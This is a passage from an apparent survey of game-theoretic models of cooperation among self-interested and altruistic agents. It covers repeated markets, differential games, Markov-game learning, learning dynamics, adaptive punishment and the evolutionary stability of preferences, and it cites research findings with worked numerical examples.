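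All of this assumes that nobody knows which round will be the last. Self-interested players who do know will defect in the last round, so they have no reason to cooperate in the one before, and the same reasoning leads them to defect in every earlier round. With w = 0.5, however, the last round has several equilibria, which players can use as rewards and punishments. In a two-round game, they can sustain cooperation in the first round by agreeing to randomise in the second if both cooperate. If one defects, that player has to accept the one-sided outcome in the second round. In *Acquired Cooperation in Finite-Horizon Games*, Milchtaich and Weiss (2002) consider another way to sustain cooperation, in which cooperating changes how the players see the game and makes defection less and less attractive. If defection eventually stops being advantageous, players may cooperate in late rounds, and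 the threat of losing that cooperation can deter defection in the first round.

In experiments with people, concern for others seems to matter less when the prospect of future interaction is enough to sustain cooperation. Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand measured altruism by how much people gave away when dividing money with someone who had no say. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with random errors, more generous people cooperated more when the game had no cooperative equilibrium, but generosity and cooperation were uncorrelated when it had one. A correlation can't isolate the effect of altruism, but the result suggests that we may learn little about an agent's stance from its behaviour in long relationships.

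### The repeated market with two sellers

In the market example, the sellers' joint profit is highest when each brings 1/4. A seller that cheats brings its best reply, (3 − w)/8, and raises its objective by (1 − w)²/64 in that round. Suppose both sellers then return permanently to the one-shot equilibrium, where each brings 1/(3 + w). In every later round, each seller's objective is lower by (1 + w)(1 − w)²/(8(3 + w)²) than if both had kept bringing 1/4.

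Both the temptation and the punishment contain the factor (1 − w)², so it cancels when one is weighed against the other. The patience needed is

(3 + w)²/(17 + 14w + w²),

which is 0.53 at w = 0 and 0.51 at w = 0.5. The temptation at w = 0.5 is only a quarter of what it was, but the punishment has shrunk almost as much, because sellers who care about each other's profits do fairly well even without an agreement.

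The result changes if the sellers name prices and every buyer goes to the cheaper one. For any w below 1, a seller would rather undercut its rival slightly than share the market, so one-shot competition drives the price down to zero, the cost of production. Concern for the rival doesn't soften the punishment of returning to that price, but it reduces the temptation to undercut, and the patience needed to sustain collusion falls to (1 − w)/2, or 0.25 at w = 0.5. A regulator concerned about collusion between pricing agents would therefore have more reason to worry about their stance towards each other in this second market than in the first.

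### When altruism weakens punishment

Economists studied this conflict in families before anyone applied it to software. In *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered*, Bernheim and Stark (1988) criticise the view that altruism always improves what a group can achieve. They argue that altruists may be extremely reluctant to punish betrayals, which makes it hard for them to enforce agreements, and that altruists can be exploited, and guarding against this can leave everyone worse off. For example, an agent that expects to bail out a careless partner might spend its budget early, on something less useful, so that nothing is left to share.

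*Can Altruism Hinder Cooperation?* (Nakao, 2008) finds that the total effect of altruism in a repeated prisoner's dilemma depends on the shape of the players' cost functions. To see why, suppose that each day two agents each choose an effort e between 0 and 1 on the other's behalf. The other gains e, and the agent loses either e²/2 or e³/3, depending on the cost function. In both cases, their combined payoff is highest when both make full effort.

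Without an agreement, an agent adds effort until the cost of the next bit exceeds w times what the other agent gains from it. With the cost e²/2, an agent with w = 0.1 stops at an effort of 0.1. With e³/3, the first bit of effort has almost no cost, and the same agent stops at 0.32. The two agents then get almost half the benefit of full cooperation without an agreement, so the threat of ending one is much weaker. With e³/3, the patience needed for full effort rises from 0.33 at w = 0 to 0.39 at w = 0.1. With e²/2, it is 1/(2 + w), which falls steadily as w rises.

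The table lists how patient players must be for full cooperation in these games. After a betrayal, players return to a symmetric one-shot equilibrium, except under the dilemma's one-sided punishment.

| Repeated game | w = 0 | w = 0.25 | w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example dilemma, one-sided punishment where credible | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Example dilemma, symmetric punishment | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
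| Two sellers naming prices | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Two sellers choosing quantities | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Effort costing e²/2 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Effort costing e³/3 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.37 |

Altruism does harm when it improves the outcome after a breakdown by more than it reduces the temptation to cause one, and only for agents whose patience is near the threshold. Very patient agents cooperate anyway. Very impatient agents can't sustain the agreement at any of these weights, so altruism helps them by improving the one-shot outcome they are left with. Even near the threshold, the harm may be small. With an effort cost of e³/3 and a patience of 0.36, self-interested agents can sustain full effort, while agents with w = 0.1 can sustain an effort of about 0.96.

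*The Limits to Altruism* (Povey 2014), a survey of the economics of altruism, describes a model of punishment with similar results. Altruists are less tempted to do harm and less willing to punish it, and they fear punishment less because they give their own welfare less weight. Over a wide range of parameters these effects cancel out and the level of altruism makes no difference, much as in the quantity-setting market. But too much altruism makes the best outcome harder to sustain.

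The damage can be larger when punishment comes from anger at free riders. *Is altruism bad for cooperation?* (Hwang and Bowles, 2012) models people who contribute to a shared project and can then give up some of their own payoff to punish one another. Each person's concern for another has a fixed part, altruism, and a part that rises or falls with how much the other contributed. Punishment begins when a low contribution makes the total negative. More altruism therefore lets people contribute less before anyone punishes them, and over a middle range people contribute exactly enough to avoid punishment.

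Suppose ten people each choose an effort e between 0 and 1. Each unit of effort gives everyone 0.2, and a person's effort lowers their own payoff by e²/2. If the desire to reward and punish others for their contributions has a weight of 0.1, Hwang and Bowles' equations imply that raising altruism from 0.02 to 0.06 halves everyone's effort, from 0.4 to 0.2, and lowers each person's payoff from 0.72 to 0.38. Raising altruism further increases effort again, but only to just under 0.4 even when altruism puts a weight of 1 on the others' average payoff. The range in which more altruism does harm is narrow in this example, but Hwang and Bowles prove that it widens as the desire to reward and punish grows.

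There is some evidence that altruists punish less. In an experiment with American students by Carpenter and colleagues, people one standard deviation higher in altruism spent 0.13 standard deviations less on punishing low contributors. The effect is small but in the direction the theory predicts.

Field evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Marginal Revolution's *Altruism toward others can hinder cooperation* (2016) quotes a study by Akresh, Chen and Moore of farming in West African households in which a man has several wives. Co-wives cooperated more efficiently with each other than husbands and wives did. The researchers' model can explain this if co-wives care less about each other than about their husbands, because they then have more to lose if cooperation with each other fails. Their checks count against some other explanations, such as women being more cooperative in general,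 but don't establish that a difference in altruism caused the pattern.

### Games in continuous time

In a repeated game, players face the same choices and payoffs in every round. A differential game instead has a state that changes continuously, at a rate that depends on everyone's actions. In *Prices of Anarchy, Information, and Cooperation in Differential Games*, Başar and Zhu (2011) analyse how much players lose by pursuing their own objectives in such games, and how the loss depends on what they can observe.

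One of their examples has N computers sending data over a shared link. Here x is the gap between the queue of waiting data and its target length, and u is a computer's adjustment to its sending rate. The gap changes at a rate equal to the sum of all the adjustments. Each computer's cost grows at the rate x² + u², so each computer benefits from closing the gap but does better if the others make the adjustments.

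In open-loop play, each computer fixes its whole schedule of adjustments at the start. In feedback play, each chooses a rule that sets its adjustment according to the current gap. With two computers and a starting gap of 1, the lowest possible cost is 0.5 each. Each computer's cost is 0.530 in the open-loop equilibrium and 0.577 in the feedback equilibrium, so both are worse off when they watch the queue.

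Feedback encourages free riding. When one computer makes an extra effort to close the gap, the other sees a smaller gap and does less. Each computer anticipates this and holds back. With open-loop schedules, extra effort by one computer doesn't reduce the other's. At the social optimum, each computer adjusts its rate by 1 for every unit of the gap, compared with 0.71 in the open-loop equilibrium and 0.58 in the feedback equilibrium.

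Başar and Zhu express these differences as three ratios. The price of anarchy, defined as in static games, is 1.06 for two computers in open-loop play and 1.15 in feedback play. It grows without limit as more computers join, and with 100 it is about 5.1 in open-loop play and 7.1 in feedback play.

The price of information compares equilibrium costs under different information. Başar and Zhu mostly divide the open-loop cost by the feedback cost, so a value below 1 means that players do better when they can't react. The ratio is 0.92 for two computers and 0.86 for three. For large populations, they prove that it lies between √2/2, about 0.71, and √2, about 1.41, provided that the state doesn't grow or shrink by itself and no player dominates. The upper limit is looser than necessary because their formula comes close to √2 only if one player dominates, which their assumptions exclude. The true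 value should therefore be close to 0.71. Their approximation suggests that two identical players would do better with feedback, but the exact costs for two computers contradict this.

The price of cooperation is the ratio most relevant to an agent's stance. It is a player's cost when every player minimises a weighted average of everyone's costs, divided by its cost when every player minimises only its own. A value above 1 means the player did worse by cooperating. Başar and Zhu analyse the other two ratios for games with one state variable and quadratic costs, giving exact formulas for open-loop play and a mixture of calculations, bounds and approximations for feedback play. They define the price of cooperation but leave its calculation to future work.

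For two computers, the calculation is short. Giving each computer a weight w on the other's cost and solving for the equilibrium produces these costs:

| Weights of the two computers | Open-loop play | Feedback play |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.530 each | 0.577 each |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.505 each | 0.516 each |
| 1 and 1 | 0.500 each | 0.500 each |
| 0.5 and 0 | 0.601 and 0.443 | 0.671 and 0.447 |

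When both computers have w = 0.5, the price of cooperation is 0.95 in open-loop play and 0.89 in feedback play. Mutual concern therefore saves more in feedback play, where free riding is worse, and removes most of the damage from feedback.

One-sided concern has the same effect as in the one-shot market. The computer that shows concern has a 13% higher cost in open-loop play and a 16% higher cost in feedback play, while its partner's cost and the pair's total cost are lower.

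Open-loop play leaves the computers better off, but if a burst of traffic suddenly lengthened the queue, they would want to abandon their original schedules, which don't account for the burst. A feedback equilibrium is still an equilibrium from any later moment and any queue length, a property that Başar and Zhu call strong time consistency and compare to subgame perfection. The better open-loop outcome is therefore available only to agents that can commit themselves not to react to such changes.

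More information can't hurt agents that share a single objective, but their best joint plan may require one of them to react to something it can't see. *Guaranteed Cost Structured Control in Infinite-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Cooperative Differential Games* (Roy and Tallapragada, 2026) studies this problem for players who have agreed to minimise a weighted sum of their costs but who each see only part of the state.

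In Roy and Tallapragada's two-player example, each player sees and directly controls one of the state's two parts. They report that no choice of weights gives a best joint plan that both players can carry out. Their equations do allow one such choice, about 0.53 and 0.47, but all others fail, including equal weights. They propose that players instead look for a plan that each can follow with its own information and that keeps the weighted total below an agreed limit. Full cooperation therefore does not remove the need to communicate or share sensors.

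### An altruism weight for Markov games

The models so far are simple enough to solve by hand, but researchers who train agents usually work with Markov games, in which the state changes step by step, partly by chance, and each agent collects rewards as it does. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) extends an altruism weight from two-player matrix games to Markov games. It also changes what the weight applies to, because agents that maximise a plain sum of rewards may accept very unequal results.

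Their approach uses proportional fairness, an idea from telecommunications that ranks outcomes by the sum of the logarithms of everyone's payoffs. Payoffs of 9 and 1 have a higher total than payoffs of 4 and 4, but a lower sum of logarithms. In the two-player version, an agent maximises

log(own payoff) + α × log(other's payoff).

When payoffs are equal, α has the same effect as the cooperation weight w. When the other player has less, an extra point for that player counts for more. For example, if an agent with α = 0.5 has a payoff of 8 and the other player has 2, the agent gives a point for the other player twice the weight of a point for itself.

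Mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium when α reaches log(T/R)/log(R/S), where T is the payoff for defecting on a cooperator, R is the payoff for mutual cooperation and S is the payoff for cooperating alone. All payoffs must be above zero, so the formula doesn't apply directly to the example dilemma, where S is 0. Adding 1 to every payoff makes them 6, 4, 2 and 1 and gives a threshold of 0.29, while adding 10 gives 0.55. With the ordinary weight w, the threshold is 2/3 in every case, because adding a constant to all payoffs doesn't change the incentives. A designer who uses logarithms therefore has to decide what counts as zero, which affects how much altruism the agents need.

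In the Markov version, the logarithm applies to each agent's expected total reward from the starting state, with later rewards discounted. An agent maximises the logarithm of its own expected total plus α times the sum of the others' logarithms. Using totals lets agents take turns, since one can work now and collect its reward later. But the totals are also averages over chance, so giving everything to the winner of a fair coin toss would score as well as an equal split with the same total.

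Xu and colleagues derive a learning rule from this objective. When an agent updates its behaviour, it divides the effect on each agent by that agent's expected total, so effects on poorer agents count for more. They tested the rule in CleanUp, a game in which seven agents collect apples that stop growing if the river becomes too polluted. Cleaning the river helps everyone, but an agent can't harvest while it cleans.

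With α = 1, agents trained on proportional fairness collected about 120 apples per episode, while those trained on the plain sum of rewards collected about 40. Only two of the seven agents trained on the sum learned to harvest. The group's Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone gets the same, was close to 0.8.

The summed objective rewards the group for every apple, so its best policy must collect at least as many as any other. The gap of 80 apples therefore arose because the agents failed to learn a good policy for that objective, probably because, as Xu and colleagues suggest, each agent's rewards had little to do with its own actions. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that newer training methods might improve the comparison. The experiment is evidence that proportional fairness was easier to learn from in this setup, and weaker evidence that it is a better goal.

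Agents did best with partial concern for others. When Xu and colleagues varied α with their main training method, agents with α = 0.7 collected the most apples. Those with α = 0.2 collected fewer because they were less inclined to coordinate the cleaning, and those with full concern for others (α = 1) did worst on total apples and equality. A second training method did best at α = 0.5, but its results were very noisy. All the tests used one game with short episodes of 100 steps. Xu and colleagues have no proof that their learning rule settles at an equilibrium, and they concede that the main method departs from the theory behind it.

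## Learning dynamics: when play settles, cycles or splits

In the market example, self-interested sellers who start from nothing and keep choosing the best reply to each other's last quantity converge to 1/3 each. If both sellers have w = 1, the best reply becomes 1/2 minus the other's last quantity. Both bring 1/2 on the first day, which drives the price to zero, then nothing on the second day, 1/2 on the third, and so on forever. The joint optimum of 1/4 each is an equilibrium, but the sellers never reach it and never earn anything, while self-interested sellers end up earning 0.111 each.

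The trouble comes from the size of the adjustments. If each seller moved only halfway towards its best reply, both would bring 1/4 on the first day and stay there. But if one seller started with a bigger share of the market, it would keep that lead indefinitely, because sellers with w = 1 care only about joint profit, and a total of 1/2 maximises it however it is divided. At w = 0, the gap would shrink by a quarter each day.

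Equilibrium analysis does not reveal either problem. Finding either one requires following the learning dynamics, the path that strategies take as agents adjust to results.

### Gradient steps with opposed and shared interests

Many learning programs adjust by gradient steps. An agent works out how a small change in its action would affect its objective, then moves in the direction of improvement by the slope times a constant s, called the step size.

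Suppose two agents choose numbers x and y, and each pays k/2 times the square of its own number. An interaction term, c·x·y, raises the first agent's payoff and lowers the second's by the same amount. The first agent wants the numbers to have the same sign and the second wants them to have opposite signs, as in matching pennies. If both agents have weight w, the interaction counts for only (1 − w)c in each one's objective, and each step changes the numbers by

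s × (−kx + (1 − w)cy) and s × (−ky − (1 − w)cx).

The terms with k pull both numbers towards zero, and the other terms make the pair circle around zero. The pull wins only if s is below

2k/(k² + (1 − w)²c²).

With k = 1 and c = 3, this limit is 0.2 at w = 0 and 0.62 at w = 0.5. At a step size of 0.3, self-interested agents move 14% further from zero with every step, while agents with w = 0.5 move 17% closer. Spite makes learning more fragile, lowering the limit to 0.05 at w = −1. The resting point at zero also has the highest total payoff, so concern for the other agent helps here without a drawback.

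The result changes if the interaction term raises both agents' payoffs, because its coefficient in each objective is then (1 + w)c. With small steps, any difference between x and y shrinks to zero, but their average grows once (1 + w)c exceeds k. With k = 1 and c = 0.8, the resting point at zero is stable at w = 0 and unstable at w = 0.5. It is still a Nash equilibrium at w = 0.5, since an agent that moves alone lowers its own objective. But if x and y both drift slightly in the same direction, each agent's move makes a further move worthwhile for the other.

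Leaving this resting point is an improvement. At x = y = 1, each agent earns 0.3, compared with 0 at the resting point. Self-interested agents would slide back to 0. In fact, for any w up to 1, the resting point becomes unstable only if 2c is greater than k, which is exactly when matching moves benefit both agents. A designer who treated convergence as the sign of success would therefore prefer the worse stance. (In this example the numbers grow without limit, whereas real actions would eventually reach some bound.)

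*Stability of Gradient Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games* (Chasnov, Calderone and colleagues, 2020) shows how to separate the opposed and shared parts of any two-agent interaction near a resting point. When steps are extremely small, the opposed part helps stability and the shared part hurts it, so the widening circles in the first example come from large steps. A companion paper by Chasnov and colleagues covers agents that each choose several numbers. In zero-sum games, where one agent's gain is the other's loss, every Nash equilibrium is stable. In potential games, where the agents' incentives fit together as if they shared one objective, every stable point is a Nash equilibrium.

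In other games, learning can settle at a point that isn't an equilibrium, so convergence doesn't prove that no agent could gain by deviating. For example, suppose the first agent chooses x and receives x²/4 + 3xy, while the second chooses y and receives −y²/2 − 3xy. When both are at zero, the first agent would gain by moving in either direction if the second stayed still. But the second agent's reaction to each move pushes the first one back, and with small enough steps both settle at zero.

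### Cycles and chaos in random games

*Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (Galla and Farmer, 2011) examines how often learning fails to settle in randomly generated two-player games, where each player has 50 possible moves. Each player keeps a score for every move. At each step, the player discounts the old scores slightly and adds what each move would have earned on average against the opponent's current strategy. Players are more likely to choose moves with higher scores.

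The outcome depended mainly on the length of the players' memories and the correlation between their payoffs, which is −1 in a zero-sum game and 0 when the payoffs are unrelated. Learning usually settled when the correlation was near −1 and memories were short. With unrelated payoffs and long memories, strategies usually cycled or became chaotic, meaning that tiny differences between starting points grew until prediction was impossible. In the most chaotic example, a move could have a probability as low as 10⁻⁷² for long periods and then suddenly become very likely. Payoffs fluctuated in bursts separated by quiet spells, a pattern that Galla and Farmer compare to financial markets.

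A cooperation weight changes the correlation. If it starts at Γ and both players have weight w, the correlation between their objectives becomes

(Γ(1 + w²) + 2w)/(1 + w² + 2wΓ).

At w = 0.5, a correlation of −0.9 rises to −0.36, which moves the game towards the region where learning often fails to settle. But the objectives also vary about 40% less from one outcome to another, so players switch between moves less sharply, which favours settling. The net effect isn't obvious. The same weight raises a correlation of −0.6 to 0.38. Galla and Farmer studied no positive correlations because they considered them less realistic, so their results leave open whether strongly cooperative agents would settle in such games.

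*Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) reports that chaos can occur even when each player has only two moves. This chaos is low-dimensional, so a few quantities are enough to describe it. Galla and Farmer had earlier pointed out that a careful observer could use past data to predict an opponent whose behaviour has few dimensions, but that the chaos in their large games often had too many dimensions for this. Chaotic play in a small game may therefore offer little protection against exploitation.

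*The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (2016) extends the analysis beyond two players and again finds cycles and both kinds of chaos. Its theory can predict the boundary of the region with a single stable outcome, but not which kind of behaviour occurs beyond it. Faster learning can also move a population across such a boundary. In an example from *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, half the agents learn three times as fast as the others. The population settles when both learning rates are low, but becomes unstable or chaotic when both rise in proportion.

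People also cycle in some games. In *Cyclic Game Dynamics Driven by Iterated Reasoning*, Frey and Goldstone (2013) had groups play a game similar to rock-paper-scissors that rewards thinking exactly one step ahead of the other players. The groups fell into regular cycles, although some economists had expected this sort of reasoning to bring players to an equilibrium. The experiment shows that people can sustain a cycle, but it provides little evidence of how common cycles are elsewhere, because the game's design strongly encourages them.

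### Exploration and concern for the future

Learning agents usually keep trying actions other than the one that currently looks best. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies how this exploration affects cooperation in stochastic games, also called Markov games. Each agent estimates the long-run value of every action and shifts probability towards actions with higher values. A bonus for randomness, with strength η, pulls the probabilities back towards equality. When learning settles, an action whose estimated value is η points higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen.

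Geng and colleagues prove that, without this bonus, learning can't draw all nearby strategies into an equilibrium in which every action has some chance of being played. In a two-state version of matching pennies, the strategies of self-interested agents that ignored future rewards moved in closed loops. With a discount factor δ of 0.95, their behaviour became chaotic. A bonus of strength 0.1 removed the chaos, and agents from all ten starting points sampled settled on playing both actions with equal probability.

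Exploration can also determine whether agents cooperate. In another of Geng and colleagues' games, two agents play a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating costs 1 and gives the other agent 5. If either defects, the environment degrades and neither earns anything until it recovers, which has a 5% chance each round. Without exploration, their equations predict that mutual cooperation is stable if δ is above about 0.20. But mutual defection is stable at every δ, because an agent can't protect the environment by cooperating alone.

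Solving the equations for δ = 0.9 gives the following outcomes. Geng and colleagues show simulated learning paths for exploration strengths of 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 5.5, one in each range.

| Exploration strength η | Stable rates of cooperation while the environment is healthy |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.9 | At most 40%, or almost 100% |
| About 0.9 to 2.0 | Almost 100% |
| About 2.0 to 4.7 | Just over 50%, or almost 100% |
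| Above about 4.7 | Just over 50% |

In the second range, agents cooperate wherever they start. Exploration makes habitual defectors cooperate now and then. When both do so in the same round, the environment stays healthy for another round, and the agents learn that cooperation has long-term value. Too much exploration disrupts cooperation just as it disrupts defection. A cooperation weight w above 1/5 can also remove the defecting outcome, because an agent would then rather give up 1 so that the other gets 5, even when the environment is about to degrade anyway.

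In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) study when self-interested agents can learn to cooperate. They prove that a pattern of play is stable under two standard learning methods if every action it prescribes is strictly the agent's best, assuming everyone follows the pattern from then on. In the table, cooperation costs c and gives the other player b. The last column uses the values from their simulations.

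| Link between cooperation and later reward | Condition for stable cooperation | With the simulations' values |
|---|---|---|
| Players remember the last round | δ > c/(b − c) | δ > 0.25 |
| Players see a partner's reputation with probability q | δq > c/b | δ > 0.22 |
| Defection lowers the benefit from bA to bB | δ > c/(bA − bB) | δ > 0.33 |
| Defection in a group of k may lower the pot's multiplier from rA to rB | k < rA + δ(rA − rB), if δ(rA − rB) is at least 1 | Groups of up to 4 |

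The first condition applies to the strategy win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates if both players did the same thing in the last round and defects otherwise. Tit for tat isn't stable, because an agent whose partner plays it learns to cooperate unconditionally if δ is above c/b and to defect unconditionally otherwise. The simulations used δ = 0.999, far above all the thresholds, so they confirm that very patient agents can learn to cooperate but don't test whether cooperation breaks down where the formulas predict.

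Agents can also appear to have learned cooperation when they have explored too little. In a one-shot game, defection is always better for a self-interested agent. Suppose two identical agents start with high value estimates for cooperation, and each chooses the action with the higher estimate but tries a random one with probability ε. Occasional defections against a cooperator earn a high reward, so the estimate for defection slowly rises until both agents switch. Mutual defection then earns little, the estimate quickly falls, and both go back to cooperating. Geng and colleagues find that this pattern can persist if ε is below 1 − √(c/b), which is 0.29 when b = 2 and c = 1. With more exploration, the pattern disappears and the agents learn to defect. The effect of exploration therefore depends on whether the game gives agents a reason to cooperate.

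Random variation in the agents' experience can help them escape defection. In a stag hunt, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable, but a run of unusual results can move agents from one to the other. Agents that learned from smaller batches of experience switched to cooperation sooner, because their results varied more. With the payoffs in Geng and colleagues' example, agents are also far more likely to move from defection to cooperation than back.

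Cooperation can last even if strategies never settle. Geng and colleagues had agents learn which of 100 strategies to use in a repeated dilemma. The population first moved to constant defection, then to tit for tat, and then to a more forgiving version of it. It then cycled endlessly among the forgiving version, unconditional cooperation and a strategy that does roughly the opposite of tit for tat. Throughout this cycle, cooperation stayed close to 100%.

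### Agents that follow each other's inclinations

An agent can also adjust how inclined it is to cooperate by watching how inclined others are. *Tuning Cooperative Behavior in Games with Nonlinear Opinion Dynamics* (Park, Bizyaeva and colleagues, 2021) models this by giving each agent an opinion z, which is positive if the agent favours cooperation and negative if it favours defection. Payoffs and other agents' opinions both push z up or down. A parameter u, called attention, sets how strongly an agent responds to the opinions of others.

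For two identical agents in the example dilemma (payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0), with Park and colleagues' other parameters set to 1 and no response to an agent's own opinion, learning settles where

z = (u − 1/4) × tanh(z) − 3/4.

The function tanh(z) runs from −1 to 1, so an agent's influence levels off as its opinion becomes extreme. The probability of cooperating is (1 + tanh(z))/2. The last term is negative because the payoffs favour defection.

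Mutual defection is stable at any level of attention, u, and mutual cooperation also becomes stable once u passes about 2.5. Park and colleagues' formula gives a critical level of 1.25 here, which is where the outcomes would split if the payoffs favoured neither action. Because the payoffs favour defection, cooperation becomes stable only at a higher level of attention. Above 2.5, the result depends on where the agents start. At u = 3, two identical agents end up cooperating only if their initial probability of cooperation is above 72%. At u = 5, 60% is enough.

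In this dilemma, a cooperation weight w above 2/3 makes cooperation the best choice whatever the other player does. More attention, by contrast, makes agents follow each other more closely, which helps cooperation if they start out inclined to cooperate but reinforces defection if they don't. In the researchers' simulations of a public goods game with 20 agents, cooperation was more likely when more agents could observe one another and when they initially favoured contributing. Agents with few connections gradually stopped contributing even if they had started out willing.

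### Punishment that adapts

In other models, agents still take their payoffs into account, while an institution adjusts how severely it punishes defection. *Adaptive Punishment in Social Dilemmas* (Ke, Yu and colleagues, 2025) assumes a large population in which more profitable behaviour spreads. Punishment becomes harsher when defectors are common and milder when cooperators are. It lowers the payoff for defecting on a cooperator and, if well targeted, compensates the cooperator. An alignment parameter, a, measures how well targeted it is. At a = 1, the compensation equals the defector's loss, and at a = 0 there is no compensation.

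Take a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 1, mutual defection pays 0, defecting on a cooperator pays 2 and cooperating alone pays −0.6. Suppose punishment grows harsher whenever more than half the population defects. The model then has three main outcomes:

- If a is below 0.3, a population in which everyone defects under maximum punishment is stable. Even the harshest penalties don't compensate a lone cooperator enough.
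- If a is between 0.3 and 0.6, cooperation and punishment keep rising and falling.
- If a is above 0.6, the population settles with half its members cooperating. At a = 0.8, punishment settles at 44% of its maximum.

Ke and colleagues' equations don't support their description of the swings in the middle range as limit cycles, which are repeating loops that nearby paths approach. For these payoffs, closed loops exist only at exactly a = 0.6. Below that value, each swing is wider than the last, and the population spends longer and longer close to universal cooperation or universal defection. Cooperators never die out completely in the equations, but a real population could lose its last few during one of these swings, and imitation alone couldn't bring them back.

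In the stable outcome, the share of cooperators settles wherever punishment stops changing, regardless of the payoffs or how well targeted the punishment is. An institution that relaxes punishment when half the population cooperates can't sustain cooperation by more than half. If it relaxed punishment only when more than 80% cooperated, the stable share would be 80%.

### What the learners know and ignore

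These models assume favorable conditions for learning. Galla and Farmer's players know what every possible move would have earned, and they update only after averaging over many rounds. Galla and Farmer cite experiments suggesting that people's memory and responsiveness could put them near the chaotic region, but those experiments used small games. Park and colleagues' agents can observe one another's inclinations, and Ke and colleagues' population is so large and well mixed that chance events affecting individual agents don't matter.

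In Geng and colleagues' analysis of exploration, agents have time to evaluate their current behaviour accurately before changing it much. They also keep a separate value for each action in each state, which is practical only in small games. Agents that use neural networks have to generalise from one situation to another, so simulations are needed to test whether the formulas apply to them.

The learners also react to one another without trying to influence what the others learn. Chasnov and colleagues call such a learner myopic, because it behaves as if its actions had no effect on its opponent's future behaviour. If one agent does anticipate that effect, it can exploit the other's learning rule, and these models no longer predict where the pair will end up.

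## Whether a stance survives when designers or selection choose it

The models so far take each agent's weight as given. In practice an owner chooses it, or customers do indirectly by keeping the programs that earn well and dropping the rest. Even an owner who cares only about its own profit can sometimes earn more with an agent that doesn't share that aim (w ≠ 0), because rivals respond to how the agent behaves.

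### An owner's choice in two markets

Suppose the owners of the two sellers in the market example each choose a weight w for their agent, both weights become public, and the agents then play once. If one owner switches its agent from w = 0 to w = −1/3, that agent counts a third of the rival's losses as gains and brings more to market. The rival's best reply is to cut its quantity from 0.333 to 0.3. The spiteful agent then sells 0.4 at a price of 0.3, so its owner earns 0.12 instead of 0.111, and the rival's owner earns 0.09.

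The other owner can do the same. A rival agent with weight w2 brings (1 − (1 + w2)q1)/2, so by choosing a weight, the first owner in effect chooses a point q1 on this line. The most profitable point is q1 = 1/(2(1 − w2)). Two agents with the same weight w bring 1/(3 + w) each, which matches the most profitable quantity only at w = −1/3. At that weight each agent brings 3/8, the price falls to 1/4, and each owner earns 0.094. If the owners can choose only between 0 and −1/3, they face a prisoner's dilemma of their own. Each earns more with −1/3 whatever the other picks, yet both would earn more if they both chose 0. The owners' rivalry raises buyers' surplus from 0.222 to 0.281.

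Positive weights can be profitable in a market where the two products differ somewhat, so a seller who charges more than its rival still keeps some customers. Each seller sets a price and sells 1 minus its own price plus half the rival's price, again at no cost. If one seller raises its price, the other's best reply is to raise its own. An agent that gives some weight to its rival's profit therefore charges more, and the rival's higher price in response brings some of the agent's customers back. By the same calculation as before, both owners choose w = +1/3.

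| | Quantity market | Price market |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents at w = 0 | 0.111 each | 0.444 each |
| One owner switches (to −1/3 or +1/3) | 0.120, rival 0.090 | 0.446, rival 0.465 |
| Both owners switch | 0.094 each | 0.469 each |
| Price before and after both switch | 0.33, then 0.25 | 0.67, then 0.75 |

Economists call the actions in the first market strategic substitutes, because each seller backs off when the other becomes more aggressive. They call those in the second strategic complements, because each seller matches the other's restraint. In the price market, even an owner who doesn't care about its rival's welfare has a reason to build in concern for the rival, although the rival gets most of the benefit if only one owner does this. Buyers pay higher prices because of the sellers' restraint.

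In both markets the weight must be hard to change as well as visible. Once the rival in the quantity market has cut back to 0.3, the spiteful agent's owner could earn 0.1225 instead of 0.12 by secretly swapping in a self-interested agent, which would bring 0.35. A rival who expects the swap has no reason to cut back. (An owner could also leave the weight alone and misreport its own payoffs to its agent, a tactic that belongs with the forms of manipulation in the next section.)

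### Preferences under selection

Selection can produce similar results without any owner doing these calculations. In economists' "indirect evolutionary approach", individuals act on their preferences, but their actual payoffs determine which preferences spread. For decades, economists had instead treated the distribution of preferences in a population as fixed, as Alger (2022) recounts in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*.

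In *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, Bester and Güth (1998) applied the approach to altruism. They compared the success of players with different preferences and found that the outcome depends on whether actions are strategic complements or substitutes. Possajennikov (2000) extended the analysis to spite, using a weight like w on the other player's payoff. The two markets above illustrate the pattern, with altruism succeeding under complements and spite under substitutes.

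*What to maximize if you must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) proves a much more general result. It considers any distortion of a player's objective that can vary in degree, including altruism, spite, overconfidence and concern for status. In almost every game with smoothly varying actions, some nonzero degree of almost any such distortion raises the player's actual payoff when opponents can see it. Selection that favours higher payoffs therefore doesn't lead to a population of pure payoff maximisers.

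Their proof separates the effect of a player's own change in behaviour from the effect of the opponent's response. Suppose one seller in the quantity market switches to w = −0.1 while the other stays at 0. If the rival kept bringing 1/3, the switch would lower the seller's profit by only about 0.0003, because profit barely changes close to its maximum. But the rival responds by bringing less, which raises the seller's profit by about 0.0036, more than ten times the loss. A small distortion of the right sign almost always has this advantage.

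The theorem doesn't predict which distortion will spread, which depends on the distortions available. Heifetz and colleagues give the example of overconfident players, who overestimate the return on their own actions by a fixed amount. Selection favours overconfidence under both substitutes and complements, whereas the favoured sign of w differs between them. Their model covers the price market above, where the favoured error is about 0.09 and the price rises to 0.73. In the quantity market, which lies at the edge of the range they consider, their formula gives an error of 0.2. Each seller would then bring 0.4 and earn 0.08, less than each would earn if both had the favoured level of spite.

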